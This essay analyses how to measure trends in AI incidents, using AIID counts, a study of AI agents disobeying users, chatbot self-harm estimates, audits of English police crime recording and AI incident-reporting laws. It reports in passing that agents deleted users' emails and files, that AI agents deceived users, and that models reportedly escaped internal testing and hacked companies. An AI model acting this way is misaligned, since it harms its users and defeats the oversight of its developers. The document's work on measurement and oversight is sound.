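One way to adjust for press interest is to divide incidents by all news about AI. The OECD says on AIM's website that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have declined as a share of AI news. This decline makes it less likely that AI news has become more focused on harm, but it doesn't show that AI has become safer, because the share also falls when other AI news grows. For example, if incident stories double while total AI news triples because of stories about AI companies' share prices and data centres, incidents' share of AI news drops by a third.

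*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on insurance for AI systems, compares the growth of incidents with the growth of use. Its incident index averages the growth of four series: AIID entries about generative AI, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on matters such as banned accounts and removed content. Its usage index combines the numbers of users and messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on model access. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

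Leaving out one series at a time tested whether any single source was responsible for the result. The ratio still fell each time, by between 69% and 89%. It also fell in 35 of the 36 versions that left out two series from an index. In the exception, which omitted AIID and the lawsuits, the ratio rose sharply, partly because the remaining company data were incomplete for 2023.

These tests can't detect an error that all the sources share. Trout and colleagues discuss both rising attention and growing under-reporting in AIID. They "suspect underreporting heavily dominates" but don't measure either effect. If they are right, AIID entries grew more slowly than actual incidents, and part of the apparent improvement comes from missing data.

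AIID entries roughly doubled while business spending on models grew 25-fold, so entries per dollar fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level. If harm per dollar stayed constant, the probability that an incident was included in AIID must have fallen by more than 90%. That seems unlikely for deaths, but possible for routine errors that no longer interest journalists. Business spending is also a doubtful measure of exposure, since most of the incidents in the index involve consumers.

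The paper's only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's content reports and removals grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily messages to ChatGPT by a factor of 5.8, so reports and removals relative to messages fell by about 12%. But the comparison covers only one year, and a company that gets better at finding violations will report more of them.

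Journalists may also be gaining interest in some harms while losing interest in others. They could be covering more cases of delusions linked to chatbots, for example, while ignoring invented legal citations that would have made news in 2023. No single correction would then work for the whole database.

Compulsory crash reports could show whether the AIID's coverage of driverless car crashes has risen or fallen. If researchers matched 20 of the 537 crashes from 2024 to AIID entries, and 20 of the 1,021 from 2025, the inclusion probability would have fallen from 3.7% to 2.0%. The AIID count would have stayed flat while crashes nearly doubled. Researchers would need to apply the same crash criteria to both years.

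### The Observatory's two baselines

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to separate growth in AI misbehaviour from growth in talk about it. They compared the first and last months of their study, October–November 2025 and February–March 2026, using two *baseline series*, which are counts that should rise if people are simply posting more:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
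| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

Statistical tests on the daily counts showed that the rise in incidents was very unlikely to be due to chance. The baselines also rule out the simplest alternative, that users had just become more inclined to complain about AI of every kind, because incidents and negative posts should then have grown by about the same factor. Even if greater interest in the subject explained the whole 1.7-fold rise in screened posts, incidents grew 2.9 times faster than those posts.

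Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge three possible explanations for the remaining factor of 2.9. AI agents may have become more likely to disobey, or people may have used agents more. Users may also have become better at documenting what went wrong, so that more of their complaints met the threshold. If agent use doubled and users became 45% more likely to post convincing evidence, those two changes would account for the whole factor even if agents misbehaved no more often than before.

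The baselines also don't closely match the incidents. Fewer than 1% of screened posts contained credible evidence, so the series mostly tracks jokes, speculation and ordinary complaints. A closer comparison would use posts with screenshots of harmless mistakes by the same coding agents. People who post those are probably similar to people who post about disobedience, and both groups would grow as more people used agents. If those posts had also grown 4.9 times, there would be little reason to think that agents had become more deceptive.

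Publicity about one incident can also prompt people to report others. The widely shared story of an agent that deleted a user's emails appeared during the study's final month. Removing duplicates keeps that story from being counted 112 times, but it doesn't remove any separate incidents that users posted because they had read it.

In more recent figures, the size of the increase depends heavily on the month chosen for comparison. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported the Observatory's July results. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gave the exact counts as 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 1,664 so far in 2026. If that total runs to the end of July, the first five months averaged 240 incidents, so June was unusually low and July was about 28% above the earlier average.

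July's 306 incidents also average 9.9 a day, compared with 10.0 in the last month of the original study. If the Observatory's methods hadn't changed, the daily rate was no higher in July than in late winter.

People may also have paid more attention to the subject in July. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how models escaped from internal testing and hacked companies, which became public that month. A baseline for June and July would help show whether users had simply become more alert.

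Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the year's cases, and that the Observatory thinks its figures understate the problem. A constant understatement wouldn't affect the trend, but an influx of developers using agents could change how much the figures understate the problem.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues go further and estimate how many conversations about suicide or self-harm American users had with chatbots each year, and how many of those conversations went wrong. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that rate to all American chatbot users, estimating that there were 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

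They then used OpenAI's evaluations of its models to estimate how many of these conversations went wrong. They assumed that 60% did until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The table combines their results with the number of matching AIID entries. The shares and inclusion probabilities follow from their other figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
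| Share that went wrong | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |
| Conversations that went wrong | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Implied inclusion probability | 0.8 in a million | 3 in a million | 3.6 |

AIID entries grew sixfold, but on these estimates harmful conversations grew only by a factor of 1.7, and the chance that any one conversation went wrong fell to about 0.56 of its former level. (The paper prints this ratio inverted, as 3/1.7.) The rest of the rise in entries came from a higher inclusion probability, so coverage of this subject seems to have increased.

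The entry counts are too small to say by how much. Without safety tests and composite stories, they rose only from two to six, and chance could produce that difference even if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

The estimate of harm per conversation depends on whether OpenAI's evaluations reflect real conversations and whether other companies' chatbots improved as much as OpenAI's. It doesn't depend on AIID, and it depends little on the 0.15% figure, which appears in both harm and exposure and cancels out if it stayed constant.

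To vary the second assumption, suppose that other companies' chatbots handled 35% of the conversations in 2025 and still failed in 60% of them. The overall failure rate would be 43% instead of 33%, and harm per conversation would have fallen to 71% of its 2024 level. About 5.1 million conversations would have gone wrong instead of 4 million.

The first assumption is harder to check. OpenAI graded its own models on conversations it called challenging, and it had published no comparable data for models before GPT-4o. Mengesha and colleagues also note that safeguards can weaken over long conversations, and the users who died had often exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. The overall failure rate could therefore fall with little improvement in the most dangerous conversations.

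The researchers classify the case as "mitigating", meaning exposure is growing while harm per exposure is steady or falling. To express their uncertainty, they simulated many combinations in which each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. "Mitigating" received a weight of 58.6%. "Escalating", where harm per exposure rises and exposure doesn't fall, received 9.8%, and "unclassifiable" received 31.6%.

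The 58.6% is modest support for the claim that chatbots became safer. It isn't a measured probability, because the researchers chose the error factors by rough judgment. The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although both estimates use the same user numbers and the same 0.15%. An error in either shared input would largely cancel out of the ratio, but a systematic error in OpenAI's grading might not.

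Annual totals also don't show how harm changed during 2025. On the researchers' assumptions, about 31,000 conversations a week went wrong in January 2024 and about 29,000 in December 2025, even though the number of users had grown sevenfold. If user numbers grew steadily during 2025, the weekly figure peaked at roughly 150,000 in July, just before OpenAI's newer models came into use. Total harm was therefore higher in 2025 than in 2024 but had fallen steeply by the end of the year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such a reversal within a period.

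Adjusting for exposure is harder when people cause the harm on purpose. Chatbot companies can count conversations, but criminals don't publish how many scams they attempt, and failed attempts usually go unreported. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by using a broad population as the measure of exposure, which they call a weak denominator. If criminals made ten times as many calls to the same population and fooled a smaller share of the people they reached, harm per person could rise while harm per call fell.

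## Audits of recording and compulsory reporting

A count can also rise because record-keepers start to record more of what people report. Police forces don't record every crime that victims report, and an outsider can measure how many they leave out by comparing a sample of reports with the crime records. Auditors in England and Wales have done this, with some gaps, since 2003.

### Reports that never became crime records

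*Crime-recording* (2014), by the official police inspectorate, HMIC, gives the results of an inspection of all 43 police forces in England and Wales. HMIC examined 10,267 reports of crime, often by listening to the calls. For each report, its auditors decided whether the national rules required the police to record a crime, then checked whether they had.

They estimated that the police recorded 81% of the crimes reported to them, plus or minus two percentage points, which left more than 800,000 reported crimes a year out of the figures. The police failed to record 33% of violent crimes, 26% of sexual offences, 14% of criminal damage and 11% of burglaries. If victims in a district reported 100 violent crimes and 100 burglaries, a crime map would typically show 67 violent crimes and 89 burglaries.

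The way a report arrived made an even larger difference:

| Where the report arrived | Crimes the police should have recorded | Crimes they recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime-recording centre | 799 | 783 | 98% |
| Call-handling centre, as an incident | 6,081 | 4,922 | 81% |
| Separate computer systems, mostly in specialist units | 912 | 500 | 55% |

The headline figure of 81% excludes the separate systems that specialist units often used for cases involving vulnerable adults and children. These units sometimes closed a case without opening a crime record.

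Some reports left no record for auditors to check. One inspector happened to be at a police station counter when a woman reported the theft of her handbag, phone and £40. The clerk told her that the police would not record a crime without the phone's serial number, although the rules don't require it.

The police also wrongly cancelled some crimes they had recorded. Officers may cancel a record if new evidence shows that no crime took place, for example because the owner of a "stolen" car had forgotten where it was. HMIC reviewed 3,246 cancellations and judged 664 of them, about 20%, to be wrong, including more than 200 for rape. But the police put 96% of the crimes they recorded under the right heading, so selection bias was a much larger problem than misclassification, a kind of description bias.

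The inspectors mainly blamed weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules. Several forces accepted that pressure to meet targets had distorted recording in the past, although the inspectors found little firm evidence of deliberate manipulation.

Police forces differed widely in the share of reported crimes they recorded. Among crimes reported to them as incidents, West Midlands Police recorded 328 of 332 and Greater Manchester Police recorded 265 of 388. If people had reported equal numbers of crimes to both forces, the West Midlands would have appeared to have about 45% more crime. HMIC warned that its samples were too small to give reliable rates for individual forces, but chance can't explain a gap this large between the two.

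Recording has since improved. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found* gives a national rate of 92.4% for the 2021–22 inspections. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, from the same inspectorate under its newer name, puts the rate at 94.8% for 2023–25. Its inspectors also found that about 2.3% of recorded crimes should not have been in the records, partly because officers had entered some just in case. An estimate of reported crime has to allow for both errors:

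**reported crimes = recorded crimes × (1 − share wrongly recorded) ÷ recording rate**

The police recorded 5,309,536 crimes in the year to March 2025. Removing 2.3% leaves about 5.19 million. Dividing that by 0.948, the share of reported crimes that the police recorded, gives 5.47 million reported crimes, so the police failed to record about 285,000.

This formula does not account for crimes that victims never report to the police. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates that, in the year to March 2026, victims reported only 36% of the main crimes in its survey, excluding fraud and computer misuse.

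The result also depends on which cases inspectors check. When HMICFRS examined cases that the police had closed as antisocial behaviour against a particular person, it found that the police had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes in those cases. Half of the unrecorded crimes were harassment.

### How better recording raised the count

Police crime figures rose as recording improved. The police recorded 27% more violent offences in the year to March 2016 than in the year before, while the victim survey showed no significant change. *Focus on violent crime and sexual offences, England and Wales* identifies better recording as the probable main cause. Recorded violence reached 2.1 million offences in the year to March 2022, the highest since a new recording standard began in 2002. Yet the survey showed a 72% fall in violence between 1995 and the year to March 2020. ONS again attributes the rise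 in police figures largely to better recording.

The audits suggest how large this effect could be. Between the 2014 and 2023–25 inspections, the police raised their recording rate for violence from 66.9% to 93.6%, enough to produce 40% more records from the same number of reports.

The measured improvement in recording explains less of the rise in recorded crime as a whole. Excluding fraud and computer misuse, the police recorded 3.6 million crimes in the year to March 2015 and 5.2 million in the year to March 2026. If the police recorded 80.5% of reported crimes in the earlier year, as in 2014, people reported about 4.5 million. Recording 94.8% of those would have produced about 4.2 million records, and the extra 0.6 million is roughly two-fifths of the rise.

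ONS attributes most of the increase to better recording, and the audits may miss part of that improvement because inspectors mainly check reports where they expect to find a crime. Changes in police activity or in people's willingness to report could also have contributed to the increase. The calculation is rough because, as the Office for Statistics Regulation warns, a 2023 change to the counting rules means the latest recording rates cannot be compared directly with earlier ones.

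Better recording of one type of crime can also hide a fall in another. Recorded robbery rose by 10% in the year to March 2026, mainly because the police improved how they record robberies of business property. Recorded robberies of personal property fell by 9%.

Recording can deteriorate again when audits stop. HMIC compared police records with the crimes that survey respondents said they had reported. Until 1999, the police recorded about 50–60% of comparable crimes. The 2002 standard and a programme of audits helped raise the share above 90% by 2004. The audits ended in 2007, and by 2012/13 the share had fallen to about 70%, although performance targets probably also contributed to the decline.

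Regular inspections resumed after 2014, and all nine forces that the Office for Statistics Regulation interviewed credited them with improving their records. But improvements didn't always last. Sussex Police recorded 94.6% of reported crimes at its 2016 inspection but only 85.6% in the 2021–22 round.

Police-recorded crime statistics lost their official accreditation in January 2014, before HMIC published its results. According to ONS's *Crime in England and Wales QMI* (2026), only the homicide statistics have regained it, in December 2016.

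### Auditing an AI company's records

AI companies also hear about failures that never become public incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) uses the term "incident analogues" for the user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws that many companies already collect. McGregor founded AIID, which receives few incident reports from companies.

These records resemble a police force's log of calls. An auditor could draw a random sample of them, use a written definition to decide which ones describe a reportable incident, and check how many of those the company had reported to a regulator or a public database.

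Suppose the auditor finds 100 reportable incidents in the sample, and the company had reported 60 of them. Its reporting rate is 60% (95% interval about 50% to 69%). If the company sent a regulator 300 valid reports that year, it probably had evidence of about 500 reportable incidents (range about 430 to 600).

If one complaint in 10,000 describes such an incident, an auditor would need a simple random sample of about a million complaints to find 100. Police inspectors save time by sampling reports whose initial label suggests a crime. Someone auditing AI complaints could use a language model to select likely cases, but would also need a random sample of the rest. A company might close a serious complaint as "user error", much as the police closed harassment as antisocial behaviour, and a search that relied on those labels would miss it.

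The sample should also cover every route by which complaints arrive. An audit of police crime-recording centres alone would have put the recording rate at 98%. Similarly, an AI company might keep good records of customer support tickets while warnings from its safety staff remain in private chat channels.

Internal logs would reveal some failures that nobody complained about, such as a coding agent deleting a file without the user noticing. Auditors would need complete logs and access to private conversations to find these failures.

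HMIC has a legal duty to inspect police forces, so a force can't replace it after a bad result. An auditor that an AI company hires and pays would be less independent. A regulator that already receives incident reports would be a better choice if it had the power to see the underlying records and enough technical staff to understand them.

Hospitals, banks and other deployers of AI systems are too numerous to audit one by one. A regulator could estimate a sector's reporting rate by inspecting a random sample of them. It would need a much larger sample from each hospital to compare individual hospitals.

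AI companies could also create a post like that of the crime registrar, who has the final say in each police force on whether to record a crime. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that forces had become stricter about separating the staff who record crime from those who monitor performance. An AI company could likewise give decisions about incidents to someone who doesn't answer to the head of the product involved.

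As with the police, the first audits would probably raise the number of reports even if harm stayed the same. Regulators could publish the reporting rate alongside the count so readers can correct for the change.

### What companies must report

An audit needs a rule that defines a reportable incident, and few such rules exist for AI. Apart from the compulsory American crash reports, Mengesha and colleagues identify reporting duties as of May 2026 only in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York.

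| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, or less for deaths and some other cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
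| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind, to the state | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | A few large frontier developers, to the state | Similar to California | 72 hours |

In the EU, many AI systems used for hiring and credit scoring count as high-risk. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in some cases until December 2027. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so such a delay would also postpone the reports.

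These laws leave out many harms. Mengesha and colleagues say the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many incidents that most people would consider serious. California's threshold is much higher. A teenager's suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot would probably not meet it, and neither would a credit model that wrongly refuses thousands of applicants.

California's law also covers deception by AI models, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026, *Deviant Machines*).

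Little of this information will reach the public. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that neither state law requires public disclosure of incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized summary each year from 2027. This summary could give a total, but researchers would not be able to use it to match individual incidents with AIID entries.

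H.R. 9333, introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would prepare for federal incident reporting. McGregor describes the introduced version as an attempt to define the full range of relevant terms, from vulnerabilities to catastrophes, starting with voluntary measures.

### Does liability stop companies from keeping records?

AIID's founders hoped that companies and governments would build and share their own incident collections. That has not happened on the scale they wanted, and McGregor thinks companies hold back mainly because of legal liability. Someone who sues over a defective product must show that it caused harm, and can demand the company's internal documents as evidence. An honest account of what went wrong would therefore help the plaintiff as well as the engineers trying to fix the product.

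The risk has grown as courts apply product liability law to software. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 related lawsuits were pending. The threat of liability gives the companies best able to explain their failures strong reasons not to record them.

This is plausible, but McGregor argues from incentives and doesn't measure how many failures companies leave unrecorded. Companies also need records to fix faults and to show a court that they took complaints seriously.

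If the argument is right, an audit can find only those unreported incidents that a company wrote down. It would miss one that an employee mentioned only in a meeting, just as HMIC would have missed the stolen handbag if its inspector had not been at the counter.

McGregor advises companies to collect incident information internally and have their lawyers turn it into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. This could make products safer, but it could also make audits harder because some of the documents may be legally confidential.

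The advice to governments is to start with AI security incidents. Governments and companies have shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades and generally agree that it benefits both. Collecting evidence of harm that could be used against powerful companies is politically harder. Once a government has experience with security incidents, it can extend the reporting system to other kinds of incidents.

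A database built this way would contain reports of hacked AI agents but none of wrongful refusals of credit. McGregor recommends labelling it as AI security-incident data, which would make that limit clear to readers.

The case for compulsory reporting starts from the same incentives. Under a voluntary system, a company that reports half of its failures looks worse than an equally unsafe rival that reports none. Requiring both to report reduces this disadvantage, provided someone checks that they comply.

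Whether to make reporting compulsory is only one of the choices in designing a reporting system. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's 2025 framework for AI incident reporting, based on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats enforcement, anonymity and what happens after a report as separate questions. A government could require reports and still limit their use in court. In American aviation, people who sue for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, although they can establish the facts in other ways. Similar protection for AI incident reports would answer part of the liability objection without making reporting voluntary.

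### Biases in compulsory reports

Compulsory reports would depend less on journalists' interests, but they would have their own biases. They would leave out every incident below the legal threshold, and weighting can't restore the missing incidents. If a medical chatbot harms 1,000 people, but only ten badly enough to meet the legal definition, a company that obeys the law would send the regulator ten reports.

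Companies also have discretion over incidents near the threshold. Under Article 73, a company must report once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. One company may report as soon as a patient's family complains, while another may investigate for two weeks and decide that the doctor was at fault. HMIC found a similar problem in police forces that investigated a reported crime before deciding whether to record it, and recommended that they record nearly all crimes at the first contact with the victim.

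The same problem affects what is known about AI systems that misbehave during training or testing. Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the criminological idea of the dark figure to these cases, because outsiders mostly see what developers detect and choose to disclose. The company that runs an AI agent also controls the logs, decides what to call an event and chooses when to announce it. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that a good reporting system would count both the failures and the cases in which safeguards worked.

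Companies that look harder for failures will report more of them. Suppose two companies each have 500 reportable incidents. The first monitors its systems closely and detects 60% of its incidents, while the second detects 10%. If both report everything they find, the regulator receives 300 reports from the first and 50 from the second, so the more careful company appears six times as dangerous. Checking complaints against reports would not correct this, because both companies reported every incident they knew about.

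Auditors could estimate a company's detection rate by planting known failures in its test systems and counting how many its monitors catch. If monitors caught 30 of 50 at the first company and five of 50 at the second, dividing each company's reports by its detection rate would give about 500 incidents for both. The second estimate would be much less certain because it depends on only five detections. Both estimates would be too low if planted failures were easier to catch than real ones, which is likely, because auditors can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of.
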